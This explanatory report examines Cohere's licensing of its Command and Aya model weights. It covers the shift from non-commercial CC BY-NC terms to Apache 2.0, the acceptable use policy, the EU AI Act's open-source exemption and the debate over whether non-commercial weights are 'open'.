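# Cohere's model licences and the dispute over non-commercial "open" weights

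## The models, their licences and what the terms allow

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, founded it with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. Gomez also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Cohere's commercial language models form the Command family. The company also runs a research lab, Cohere Labs, formerly called Cohere For AI (C4AI). The lab describes its work as fundamental research through open collaboration and is best known for Aya, a series of multilingual models and datasets.

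Cohere and its research lab both publish the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A model has open weights if the public can download them, whatever the licence allows. Open source is a stricter term, which the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit body, defines as allowing anyone to use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose.

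Cohere has used two licences for its weights. Apache 2.0 is a permissive open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and requires little more than that people who redistribute the work keep its notices. CC BY-NC 4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that allows sharing and adaptation with credit, for non-commercial purposes only. Cohere usually adds an acceptable use policy to this second licence, a list of forbidden uses that binds the user as part of the licence. Critics deny that models released on those terms are open.

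### The releases since 2024

A base model has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions. Most releases start from one, either the developer's own or someone else's. Model sizes are given in parameters, which this report treats as the same as weights, so 13B means 13 billion parameters.

| Date | Release | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Aya 101 | Google's mT5-xxl, 13B | Apache 2.0 |
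| March 2024 | Command R | Cohere's own | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| April 2024 | Command R+ | Cohere's own, 104B | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| May 2024 | Aya 23 | Command family | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| October 2024 | Aya Expanse, 8B and 32B | Command family | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| March 2025 | Aya Vision, 8B and 32B | Cohere's own, plus an image encoder | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| March 2025 | Command A | Cohere's own, 111B | CC BY-NC, use policy |
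| July 2025 | Command A Vision | Command A, plus an image encoder | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| August 2025 | Command A Reasoning and Command A Translate | Cohere's own, 111B | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| February 2026 | Tiny Aya | Cohere's own, 3.35B | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| Later in 2026 | Tiny Aya En-Thinker | Tiny Aya | CC BY-NC, use policy |
| March 2026 | Transcribe (speech to text) | Cohere's own, 2B | Apache 2.0 |
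| May 2026 | Command A+ | Cohere's own, 218B | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2026 | North Mini Code | Cohere's own, 30B | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Transcribe Arabic | Transcribe | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2026 | North Micro Vision | Cohere's own 2B, plus an image encoder | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | North Small Translate | Cohere's own, 218B | CC BY-NC |
| December 2026 | Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano | Cohere's own | Apache 2.0 |

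Aya 101 is the only Aya model licensed for commercial use. According to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101*, it uses the mT5-xxl architecture and follows instructions in 101 languages, and the lab chose the Apache 2.0 licence to further its multilingual mission. Every later Aya model started from weights that Cohere had trained itself and is licensed only for non-commercial use. Cohere Labs built Aya Expanse, for example, by combining the Command family with a year of its own multilingual research. Even the Tiny Aya base model, with 3.35B parameters, is under the same terms as the 111B-parameter Command A.

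For two years the Command models were non-commercial too. Cohere's *Release Notes* (2026) announced Command A Reasoning without naming a licence. However, the *Command A* entry in the OSAI Index, a database that grades the openness of AI models, lists it under CC BY-NC 4.0 and the acceptable use policy.

Command A+ broke with that in May 2026. VentureBeat called it Cohere's first fully Apache 2.0 model and credited the claim to a post by Gomez on X, though Cohere (2026) claimed no first of any kind in its own announcement. Taken literally, VentureBeat's claim is wrong. Aya 101 had been available under the same licence for more than two years, and Cohere (2026) had released Transcribe, a speech recogniser it trained from scratch, under Apache 2.0 on 26 March 2026, eight weeks before Command A+. Command A+ was the first Command model under Apache 2.0. It was also the first language model in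 the table that Cohere had both trained itself and released under that licence, since Aya 101 started from Google's weights and Transcribe only turns speech into text.

Cohere still releases some models for non-commercial use only. Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (10 September 2026) announced a translation model with the same total and active parameter counts as Command A+. It is licensed for research and non-commercial use, with commercial licences available to enterprises. Tiny Aya En-Thinker, a small model that reasons in English and answers in the user's language, is also non-commercial, and Cohere Labs directs anyone interested in commercial use to Cohere's sales team. The name of a model family therefore no longer indicates its licence. For example, a company may build a product on North Mini Code for free but must pay to build one on North Small Translate.

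Cohere does not appear to have relicensed its older models. In August 2026, three months after Command A+ came out, Cohere Labs still listed Command R+ as non-commercial, and the pages for Command A and Aya Expanse 32B had not changed.

### The non-commercial licence, clause by clause

Cohere's licence is the standard Creative Commons text with a paragraph added at the end. Section 2(a) grants worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable permission to reproduce and share the weights, and to make, reproduce and share adapted versions of them. Both permissions are for "NonCommercial purposes only". The grant does not mention running a model, but running one requires copying its weights into a computer's memory, so the permission to reproduce presumably covers it. The grant does not cover patents or trademarks, whereas Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence.

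Anyone who receives a copy of the weights automatically gets the same licence offer directly from Cohere. People who pass the weights on may not add restrictions, and under Section 3 they must credit Cohere, keep its notices, link to the licence and indicate any changes. These duties apply only to sharing, so a researcher who fine-tunes Aya Expanse and keeps the result on a laptop does not have to credit Cohere.

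Most disputes about the licence would depend on its definition of NonCommercial, which is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This covers the purpose of the use, not the kind of user, so a company can in principle use the weights non-commercially and a university can use them commercially. "Primarily" leaves some room for incidental gain, but it is unclear how much. The only example in the text is of people swapping files without payment, which gives little guidance on using a language model.

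If a user breaches the licence, Section 6 automatically ends all their rights under it, without notice from Cohere. The rights return automatically if the user cures the violation within 30 days of discovering it. After that, only Cohere can restore them, and even after a timely cure it can seek remedies for the original violation. This works well for a missing credit, which takes minutes to fix, but the clause doesn't say how a firm would cure six months of commercial use. Stopping might be enough, or the firm might also have to delete whatever it built.

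The licence can be "irrevocable" and still terminate automatically, because Cohere cannot withdraw it from someone who complies. Cohere may stop distributing a model, or offer it on other terms, without ending the licences that people already hold. When it removed Aya Expanse 8B and Aya Vision 8B from its paid API in April 2026, people who had downloaded the weights kept their rights.

The added paragraph, the Acceptable Use Addendum, makes the whole grant conditional on following the Cohere Labs acceptable use policy. It incorporates the policy by reference, using a web address, so any breach of the policy also breaches the licence and terminates it automatically. But the addendum doesn't specify a version or date. Someone who downloaded Command R in 2024 might be bound by the policy as it stood then or by the current one. The first reading seems better, because the second would let Cohere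 narrow an irrevocable licence by editing a web page, but the text doesn't rule out either. A cautious user would save a copy of the policy on the day of the download.

### The acceptable use policy

Cohere Labs' short policy requires users to obey applicable law and forbids them to "use or allow others to use" its models or "model derivatives" for any purpose on a list. Most of the list is common in AI companies' terms: violence and hate speech, harassment, sexual exploitation, collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without lawful authority or consent, and fraud. The fraud item is broader than its title, since it covers passing off generated content as human-written, along with spam, fake reviews and deepfakes.

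The last item differs from the others because the conduct it forbids harms nobody, except perhaps Cohere's business. Cohere Labs prohibits "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes", where synthetic data means training examples or other data written by a model. Its examples include training, improving or benchmarking model derivatives, and developing products or services connected with that work.

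The policy's ban applies to the act of generating text, which the Creative Commons licence cannot easily restrict by itself. The licence covers copies and adaptations of the weights, and a paragraph of Turkish that Aya Expanse generates is not obviously either. Under the licence alone, a firm could argue that it may use the text as it likes once it exists.

The policy also drops the licence's word "primarily". The licence allows some commercial benefit if that is not the main aim, while the policy refers to "commercial purposes" without defining the phrase. A lab that generates a dataset mainly for a paper and partly for a company sponsoring the work may well satisfy the licence's definition and still break the policy. Cohere Labs does not define "model derivatives" either. A fine-tuned copy of Aya Expanse must be one, but it is much less clear whether a separate model trained on Aya Expanse's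 outputs counts.

### The download form

Cohere Labs gates Aya 23 on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open weights. Visitors can see the list of files but cannot open them until they log in and agree to the conditions. Users accept the licence, share contact information for Cohere to use under its privacy policy, and receive emails about its research, events and products, which they can unsubscribe from. The settings file in Cohere's *aya-vision-8b* repository lists the fields of that model's access form: name, affiliation, country, and a checkbox labelled "I agree to use this model for non-commercial use ONLY".

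Gating and non-commercial terms do not always go together. Dell's model catalogue lists Cohere Labs' *Cohere Transcribe* as gated, although it is under Apache 2.0, while Aya 101 and North Mini Code have no access form. Since both licences let people pass the weights on, someone who gets them from another user may never see the form.

### Four users under both licences

Suppose a university lab, a charity, a start-up and a larger firm each want a multilingual model, and can choose between Aya Expanse 32B on non-commercial terms and Command A+ under Apache 2.0. Only the Aya Expanse terms raise complications. All four may run Command A+, fine-tune it, charge for it and train other models on its output. If they redistribute it, they must keep the required notices and mark the files they changed.

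A lab wants to fine-tune Aya Expanse on Persian poetry, write a paper and publish the new weights. This is the use that the licence fits best. The lab must credit Cohere and indicate its changes. It may choose a licence for its own contribution, but Cohere's terms still apply to the underlying weights, so it cannot release the whole model under Apache 2.0. A problem arises if the lab also publishes a synthetic dataset generated with the model, and a company later trains a product on it. The company has never run Aya Expanse and may never have agreed to Cohere's terms. The lab did not generate the data for a commercial purpose, and it let the company use only the model's output, not the model itself. On a literal reading neither has broken the policy, but it is hard to believe that Cohere intended that result.

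A charity that translates health leaflets into Hindi and gives them away is almost certainly within the terms. The definition concerns purpose, so charitable status alone would not be enough. If the charity charged hospitals for the service, even just to cover its costs, it would be receiving monetary compensation, and someone would have to decide whether that was the primary aim. The charity could also break the policy's rule against passing off generated text as human-written if readers had cause to think a person had done the translation.

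The start-up sells a translation app, so it may not build the app on Aya Expanse without a separate agreement. VentureBeat described the same arrangement for Command R and R+, where commercial users had to buy an enterprise licence or go through Cohere's API. A prototype with no customers earns nothing, but the definition also covers uses "intended for" commercial advantage, so a prototype of a paid product probably falls outside the licence from the first day. It is less clear whether the start-up may test Aya Expanse for a week to decide whether to buy a licence. A strict reader would call that commercial too, though Cohere would have little reason to object.

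The larger firm runs Aya Expanse on its own servers, where no customer sees it, to generate a million question-and-answer pairs, and then trains its own customer-service model on them. Even though the work stays in-house, the terms forbid it under both the limit on commercial copying of the weights and the ban on synthetic data. Using the pairs only as test questions for the firm's product is also forbidden, because Cohere Labs specifically names benchmarking. It is unclear what counts as synthetic data. The term could cover every output, in which case the start-up's translations also break the policy, or only material generated to develop a model or product. The difference would matter most to someone whose use of the weights passes the "primarily" test but has a commercial side.

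### Whether copyright covers weights

The licence terms depend on the assumption that Cohere has rights in the weights. Copyright protects works that people author. Cohere's engineers choose a model's design and training data, but a training program computes its billions of weights. Whether the engineers' choices are enough to make the weights a protected work is unsettled. European law has a separate right in databases, which Section 4 of the licence covers, but it is doubtful that a set of weights counts as a database under that law.

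The licence's wording makes this question riskier for Cohere than it needed to be. The licence grants only copyright and similar rights that apply to the use. Under Section 2(a)(2), its terms do not apply where an exception such as fair use does. Section 8 more broadly disclaims any restriction on uses that would be lawful without the licence's permission. If no copyright or similar right exists in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, so the non-commercial limit does not apply. The use policy would probably not apply either, because the addendum imposes it as a condition of the grant.

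Cohere could fall back on contract law, which does not depend on copyright. The licence's opening lines would let a court treat it as an agreement between Cohere and the user. But a contract binds only the people who enter into it, and someone who copies the weights from another site may not have agreed to one. Section 8 would also be part of the contract, so a user could argue that Cohere had promised not to restrict uses that need no permission.

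The tick-box on the download form may therefore be more useful to Cohere than much of the licence. By ticking it, the user directly promises non-commercial use, and under Section 7 any agreement outside the licence text is independent of the licence. The form also gives Cohere the user's name and affiliation. However, Cohere could sue only that user for breach of contract. If copyright applied, Cohere could also demand that websites take down unlicensed copies, and could sue people it had never dealt with.

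## Cohere's reasons for each choice

Cohere gave reasons for releasing Aya 101 under Apache 2.0, for publishing the first Command weights on non-commercial terms, and for allowing commercial use of Command A+ in 2026. It does not seem to have explained why the Aya series became non-commercial in May 2024, or why Tiny Aya still is.

### From Aya 101 to Aya 23

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Aya Model* that they paid close attention to where Aya 101's training data came from because they aimed to release the model under Apache 2.0. A permissive licence is less useful to a business if the model was trained on data whose terms forbid commercial use.

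The Aya researchers chose Google's mT5 as their base model because it had been trained on text in 101 languages, more than any other open-source base model, and a model struggles to pick up a new language during fine-tuning. They admitted that mT5 dated from 2019 and was weaker than newer models.

The team chose among existing English and multilingual datasets using filters from the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that records the licences of training data. They selected 161 datasets whose creators reported a licence that allows commercial use, containing about 1.6 million examples in total. One drawback was that permissively licensed datasets tend to be academic exercises with short answers, and the answers in this collection averaged only 78 characters. The check also relied on the creators to report their licences accurately.

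For longer answers, the team used ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms forbade training other models on ChatGPT's answers, so the team kept only the users' questions and had Cohere's Command model answer them. That produced about 62,000 English examples, which a translation model turned into 6.8 million examples in 93 languages. Cohere's terms also forbade training on its models' output, but the company made an exception for the researchers.

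In February 2024 Cohere let the output of its flagship product be used to train a model that anyone could use commercially. That output made up between 10% and 22.5% of the examples in the three training data mixtures that the team compared.

Three months later the lab replaced mT5 with Cohere's Command series as the base for its new models. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) called mT5 outdated in both knowledge and performance. The lab also cut the number of languages to the 23 that Command R was originally trained on, but kept much of the rest of the method.

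| Step | Aya 101 | Aya 23, 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Google's mT5 | Cohere's Command R |
| Existing public datasets | Filtered for licences that allow commercial use | Same filter |
| Synthetic data | Command's English answers, machine-translated | Command R+'s answers, written directly in 23 languages |
| Cohere's ban on training on its output | Special exception | Special exception |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC, use policy |

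Cohere most likely changed the licence because it had changed the base model. Releasing a fine-tuned mT5 gave away nothing that Cohere sold. But the 35B version of Aya 23 was a further fine-tuned version of Command R, which Cohere was charging businesses to use. Under Apache 2.0, those businesses could have used a multilingual version of the same product for free.

This is an inference, because Cohere For AI gave no reason for the licence in its launch post, *C4AI Launches Aya 23, 8B and 35B Parameter Open Weights Release* (2024), which offered the models for "fundamental research and safety auditing". The lab was careful, though, to describe Aya 101 as open source and Aya 23 as open weights.

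Other explanations fit less well. The researchers still preferred data that allowed commercial use, which would have been odd if the data were preventing a permissive licence. Their stated purpose hadn't changed either, since both papers express the hope that the release will help "researchers and practitioners" build multilingual models and applications. The synthetic data did change, since Command R+ was a stronger model than the original Command, but Cohere had already allowed an Apache-licensed model to be trained on its flagship's output once.

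The licence for the 8B version of Aya 23 is harder to explain, because Aryabumi and colleagues linked only the 35B version to a named product. Cohere may have been unwilling to give away any weights it had paid to train from scratch, whether or not it sold that exact model. Or it may have copied the licence of Command R, released two months earlier, without reconsidering the question. The licence changed when Cohere moved to its own weights, and no one else's terms are known to have required the change.

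### The stated reasons for non-commercial weights

Users asked the lab for a more permissive licence. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *License*, one user thanked it for a model but pointed out that CC BY-NC did not make it open source, and another suggested Apache 2.0 or MIT. The lab replied that it had released the weights so that researchers and developers could "experiment, explore and build", but specifically for non-commercial purposes. It said it had used a Creative Commons licence because people already knew those licences and other machine learning models had used them. It also mentioned that it had released Aya 101 under Apache 2.0.

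Familiarity and precedent are good reasons to use a standard licence instead of writing a new one, but they don't explain why the lab wanted to exclude commercial use. On that question, the reply only restated the rule.

Gomez came closer to explaining the choice in April 2024, when Brindle asked him why Cohere had made the weights of Command R available (*Exclusive Q&A with Cohere CEO & Transformer Co-creator Aidan Gomez*). Brindle was a partner at Radical Ventures, which had invested in Cohere, so the interview was friendly, but the answers are Gomez's own. He said the release would help researchers and "allow our models to be independently evaluated". He added that all business use required a commercial licence and that Cohere would keep improving the models for its customers.

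Both of his reasons are good ones for publishing weights. Outsiders can measure a model's accuracy through an API, but with the weights they can also study its internals and repeat a test on the same model a year later. Neither reason justifies forbidding commercial use, because Apache 2.0 would have served researchers and evaluators at least as well. The restriction makes sense only with Gomez's next point, about the paid licence.

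### What Cohere stood to lose

Neither Gomez nor the lab spelled out the commercial reasons, but they are easy to infer. A permissive licence would have threatened both of Cohere's sources of income from commercial users, its API and its enterprise licences.

If Cohere's weights were free for commercial use, rival hosting companies could undercut its API. For illustration, if processing a given amount of text costs $1 in hardware and electricity, Cohere might charge $2.50 to recover the cost of training the model as well. A rival could download the weights, charge $1.20 and still make a profit, because it never paid for the training. Cohere would then have to cut its price to about the same level or lose customers. The largest cloud companies would be especially dangerous rivals, since they can run the hardware more cheaply than Cohere can.

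Private deployment is even more exposed. Cohere gives customers the model and the software to run it in their own data centres, sometimes on machines with no internet connection (Fortune, 2026). Cohere cannot access these systems remotely or switch them off, so its contract is the main thing that keeps the customer paying. If the same weights were on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, the customer could download them and pay Cohere only for help with installation, or not at all.

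There is little public evidence of what Cohere charged. In a Hugging Face thread opened by the user migtissera, a commenter claimed that running Command R commercially on one's own machines cost thousands of dollars a month, and that Cohere had ignored two emails from their small business asking to negotiate. The complaint is anonymous and undocumented, so it is weak evidence of the price. The commenter recommended fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama instead, or Mistral's models for anyone who wanted a permissive licence.

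A third risk was that competitors would use Cohere's models to train their own. Cohere's ordinary terms of use already prohibited this, as both Aya papers mention. The clause on synthetic data in the acceptable use policy seems intended to keep some of that protection for models that people run themselves, whose output Cohere cannot see.

The non-commercial licence let Cohere avoid most of these losses and still get some benefits of openness. Researchers could study and cite its models, and developers could try them at home and perhaps recommend them at work. Radical Ventures even called Command R+ the best open model of the day in its introduction to the interview with Gomez.

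### The change of policy in 2026

By May 2026 Cohere was making nearly the opposite argument, listing "no licensing restrictions" among the advantages of Command A+ when it released the model under Apache 2.0. Cohere publicly justified the change on grounds of sovereignty, and Frosst made most of that argument. According to VentureBeat, Gomez credited Frosst with championing the decision inside the company.

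Frosst uses "sovereignty" to mean control over the technology one depends on. In the announcement he argued that organisations should own their AI systems instead of renting them from a few large companies. He has drawn a comparison with Canada's nuclear industry, where a power plant may import parts but operates under domestic oversight (Romanska, 2026, *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*). On this view a country doesn't have to build everything itself, but it should avoid a single point of failure, such as a foreign supplier that could cut off access.

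He has also made a broader political argument. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reported that he wrote on the day of the release that AI could either empower its users or go the way of the internet and mobile phones, which in his view had left most people with less power. He added in a video that for AI to empower people, they had to own the technology, and that this "only happens if things are open-sourced". CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on AI* quotes him saying at a panel a week later that models should be available to run locally and that their makers should not be able to shut them off.

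In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. This made the danger Frosst had been describing much easier to believe. Cohere then received a "huge number" of enquiries, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* The order can't have caused the change of licence, because Command A+ was already out.

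Sovereignty still doesn't fully explain the licence. Customers could already pay for a private deployment that Cohere could not switch off. Apache 2.0 also lets a customer keep using the model after a contract ends, hire another firm to maintain it, or run it on ten times as many machines without asking Cohere. These freedoms are useful, especially to a government planning decades ahead, but a paid contract could provide many of them too. Fortune also noted that "sovereign AI" has no settled definition, which makes it easier for companies to claim that they provide it.

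Much of the remaining explanation is commercial. *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth* (Hemmadi, 2026) quoted Frosst as confident that letting people use and build on the model would bring "more business for us". Cohere planned to earn money from what makes a model useful to a company: installation, connections to other software, search tools, and North, its system for building AI agents. Customers would also still pay to use Command A+ on Cohere's infrastructure. Mistral, a French AI company, had made a similar bet.

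If this works, the losses described above matter less. A bank that downloads Command A+ for free still has to connect it to its document stores, control which employees can see what, and keep the system running, and Cohere hopes to charge for all of that. A rival host could undercut Cohere's API but would not have North. The briefing contained no revenue figures, so it doesn't show whether the strategy was working.

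Chinese competition probably also made the old policy less valuable. BetaKit described two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, as the most popular open-source models in the world, and reported that Chinese developers had built 41% of the AI models downloaded in the previous year. A non-commercial licence earns money only if businesses that want the model will pay for it. Once they can get a strong model elsewhere for free, many will take the advice of the commenter in migtissera's thread and use another developer's model. Cohere did not give this as a reason for the new licence, but it presented Command A+ as an open alternative for organisations worried about security and dependence on vendors. A non-commercial licence would have made it hard to offer the model as an alternative to Qwen.

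Cohere used a different argument for developers. In *Introducing North Mini Code* (June 2026), it wrote that the people "running, testing, and improving" AI should shape its future, and promised that their feedback would influence the company's plans. Cohere sells mainly to large organisations, so it has few ways besides open weights to reach individual programmers. Frosst said on BetaKit's podcast that open weights also help get Cohere's models into consumers' hands.

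In July 2026 Cohere signed an open letter in support of open-weight models, published by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The letter had 25 initial signatories, including Meta and Microsoft. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere joined within days, when the list had passed 50 names, and was the only signatory with headquarters in Canada. Frosst wrote that if users did not control AI, it would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign.

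The letter committed Cohere to less than this suggests. It defined open-weight models as ones that people can freely download, inspect, modify and run on infrastructure of their choice. That definition does not mention commercial use, so Command R arguably met it in 2024. Frosst wrote that Cohere releases both "open-weight and open-source models" and would keep doing so, which allows for either kind of licence. The signatories also called for targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation, or training one model on another's output, where it amounts to misappropriating US models. A company could therefore sign the letter and still forbid customers to train on its models' output, as Cohere's use policy does. Cohere broke no promise in the letter when it released North Small Translate on non-commercial terms two months later.

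### Why Tiny Aya stayed non-commercial

Cohere may not yet have decided to change its policy when it released Tiny Aya in February 2026, three months before Command A+. That could explain the original licence, but not why Cohere kept it afterwards or later released Tiny Aya En-Thinker on the same terms.

Cohere has not taken good opportunities to explain its licence choices. In *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), published in July, Cohere celebrated what volunteers had built with the model in a mentoring programme. One team made a voice assistant for children that works offline, and another made a tool that helps newcomers to a country understand official documents without sending the documents to a server. Cohere praised accessible models and the freedom to work on local problems, but did not mention that either team would need its permission to sell its product. Cohere Labs also gave no reason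 for the licence in the model card for En-Thinker.

Sales and model size are both possible reasons for Tiny Aya's licence, but Cohere's other releases weaken each explanation. Cohere offers four versions of Tiny Aya through its API, so it might be protecting those sales. But it also sells access to Command A+, which it released under Apache 2.0. Size might matter because Tiny Aya can run on a phone. A developer who puts it in an app needs no installation service or connectors, so Cohere would have little else to sell them. But in August Cohere released North Micro Vision, which is even smaller, under Apache 2.0.

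Cohere may instead think customers will pay for translation on its own. Its documentation lists translation first among Tiny Aya's strengths, and North Small Translate also has a non-commercial licence. This would explain both exceptions, but it fits En-Thinker less well, since the lab designed that model mainly for reasoning.

The simplest guess is that Cohere chose Tiny Aya's licence out of habit, which would make it more an oversight than a decision. Every Aya model since Aya 23 has had the same licence, and Frosst's campaign was mostly about the company's products, not the lab's research models. If it was an oversight, it is strange that Cohere has left it in place, because Frosst's argument for owning AI instead of renting it applies at least as well to a start-up serving Yoruba or Khmer speakers as to a bank.

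## The case that non-commercial weights are not open

Cohere's critics argue that a model isn't open if a business needs the developer's permission to use it. If "open" means open source, they are right, and Cohere doesn't claim otherwise. Their case is less clear if it means "open weights", the label Cohere uses. Some researchers also think that licences get too much attention in this dispute.

### The definitions

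The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, sets ten conditions for a software licence. The sixth says that a licence must not stop anyone from using a program "in a specific field of endeavor", and its first example is a ban on business use. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reason: "We want commercial users to join our community, not feel excluded from it."

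Cohere's limit to non-commercial purposes plainly breaks this condition. So does its acceptable use policy, because the condition has no exception for harmful uses. Licences may remind users that export controls exist, but the Open Source Initiative objects even to making compliance with those controls a licence term. Cohere's policy makes obeying all applicable law a term of the licence.

The Open Source Initiative has a separate definition for AI, which requires the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, and specifies that people must be able to use it "without having to ask for permission". Cohere's terms do not meet the requirements for use, modification and sharing, because they limit each to non-commercial purposes. They come closer on study, because any researcher can download the weights and examine them. But the definition also requires the training code, and enough information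 about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under this definition, weights released without these are not "open source weights", whatever their licence.

Non-commercial licences also fail the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition of openness for data and content, according to the P2P Foundation's *Open Definition*. This matters because one possible defence of Cohere is that the rules above were written for software, and weights aren't software. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying models by what their developers release, treats weights as data and considers open-data licences more suitable for them.

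A better reply for Cohere is that it called these models "open weights". Cohere For AI kept to that phrase when it launched Aya 23, and Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-global* describes Tiny Aya as an "open weights research release".

Other people were less careful:

- OODA Loop's *Cohere launches open weights AI model Aya 23* (2024) reported that the lab had "open sourced" the weights.
- VentureBeat's *Cohere's first vision model Aya Vision is here* praised the model's "open-source nature" in the same article that warned businesses about its licence.
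- OODA Loop's *Cohere launches a family of open multilingual models* explained that Tiny Aya's code was available "for anyone to use and modify", which confuses weights with code and leaves out the ban on commercial use.
- In the Hugging Face thread that migtissera opened, one user insisted that Cohere's own website called Aya 23 fully open source, then realised that the page was about Aya 101.

These four examples suggest that "open weights" gives some readers the wrong idea, but they don't show how common such mistakes are, and Cohere isn't responsible for them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that the word "open" in this phrase is misleading because licences can be restrictive and the training data is usually missing.

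### The AI Act's exemption

The difference between open weights and open source has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

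Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence qualifies only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's list of disqualifying restrictions includes a limit to "non-commercial or research-only use" and a requirement to buy separate commercial licences for specific uses. Cohere's terms include the first restriction and, in effect, the second. In *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the law firm Slaughter and May also interprets the guidelines as excluding non-commercial licences.

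Cohere's non-commercial models would also fail because a provider can't claim the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The European Commission says this includes a provider that offers a model free for academic use but charges for commercial use. It takes a similar view of providers that require personal data in exchange for access, unless they use the data only for security and gain nothing commercially. Cohere's download form for Aya 23 doesn't meet that exception, because Cohere also uses the contact details for marketing. Moving Aya 23 to Apache 2.0 would therefore not qualify it for the exemption unless Cohere also changed the form.

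The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about use policies. It accepts safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Cohere's bans on violence and fraud might pass, but its ban on commercial synthetic data would be hard to defend on those grounds, because it mostly protects Cohere.

Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include Aya Expanse, Command A and Command A Vision, which reached the market two days before the cutoff. For later models, such as Tiny Aya, the duties apply from release if the model is general enough, and was trained with enough computing power, to count as general-purpose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

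Cohere could answer that none of this settles what "open" means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding, that they concern only the AI Act, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say in interpreting the Act. The guidelines also define a free and open-source licence, which Cohere never claimed these models had. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Some of the Aya models might qualify, but that would be hard to argue for Tiny Aya because Cohere sells access to it.

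Losing the open-source exemption is also manageable for Cohere. It must write documents that many of its government and banking customers would probably want anyway, and its announced merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, should make it easy to find a representative in the EU. Critics can still use the legal point, because a regulator independently reached the same conclusion as the Open Source Initiative about commercial use.

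### The Creative Commons name

Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the CC licences, lets people add restrictions to its licences, but they may not call the result a Creative Commons licence. *Modifying the CC licenses* applies this rule to any change in a licence's text and to limits on its permissions set elsewhere, such as in a website's terms of use.

Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License* seems to break this rule. Its title is "Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 International Public License with Acceptable Use Addendum", and the addendum makes the permissions depend on a policy that isn't in the standard licence. The title discloses the addendum, but the Creative Commons policy has no exception for disclosed changes.

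The rule exists because a standard licence saves time: someone who has read CC BY-NC once should know the terms when they see the name. Cohere's version uses the same name, but people have to read further to know its terms, and the name sometimes appears without the warning to do so. For example, in *Added license info to the yaml header*, prithivida proposed labelling Command R on Hugging Face as plain "cc-by-nc-4.0", and Sara Hooker, who then led the lab, accepted the change. Anyone browsing models by licence would have seen that label first. In the *License* discussion, after the lab had explained its choice, another user asked what the "acceptable use addendum part" was.

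The lab has also read the non-commercial limit more broadly than the standard text clearly supports. In *Question*, mrfakename asked whether people could sell a model's output if they didn't host the model commercially. A member of the lab replied that the licence covered "both hosting model as well as using its outputs". The use policy's ban on synthetic data might support that answer, but someone who knew only the ordinary CC BY-NC licence would have no reason to expect it.

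In its defence, Cohere accurately told users that it had "based" its licence on CC BY-NC. Choosing a Creative Commons licence was also reasonable if weights are more like data than software, because Creative Commons recommends against using its licences for software but allows them for databases. Breaking a trademark policy doesn't make the licence invalid between Cohere and its users. Creative Commons accepts that it can't prevent separate agreements, so Cohere could keep every term and rename the document. This is the easiest of the critics' complaints to fix, and it has little bearing on whether the models are open.

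### What it costs to ask

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, called Command A "open weights but very much not open source", citing both the non-commercial licence and the use policy (Willison, 2025). In the same post, he announced that his command-line tool now supported the model. He also noted that Cohere offered commercial use through its API or at "contact us" prices.

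Unpublished prices are a practical problem. A developer who wants to build on Command A has to write to a sales team, wait, and negotiate without knowing whether the price will be $50 or $50,000 a month, while one using Apache 2.0 weights can start the same afternoon. Many won't bother if a free model is nearly as good. The small business in migtissera's thread on Aya 23's page asked about Command R and, by its own account, got no answer.

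There may be an innocent explanation, such as a busy sales team or a lost email. The lab did reply in mrfakename's thread, inviting anyone who wanted a commercial exception to write to the sales address. Still, the complaint shows why the Open Source Initiative insists that people be free to use a system without asking permission. Even if Cohere were willing to grant every request, a small firm would have to wait for an answer and would have no remedy if none came.

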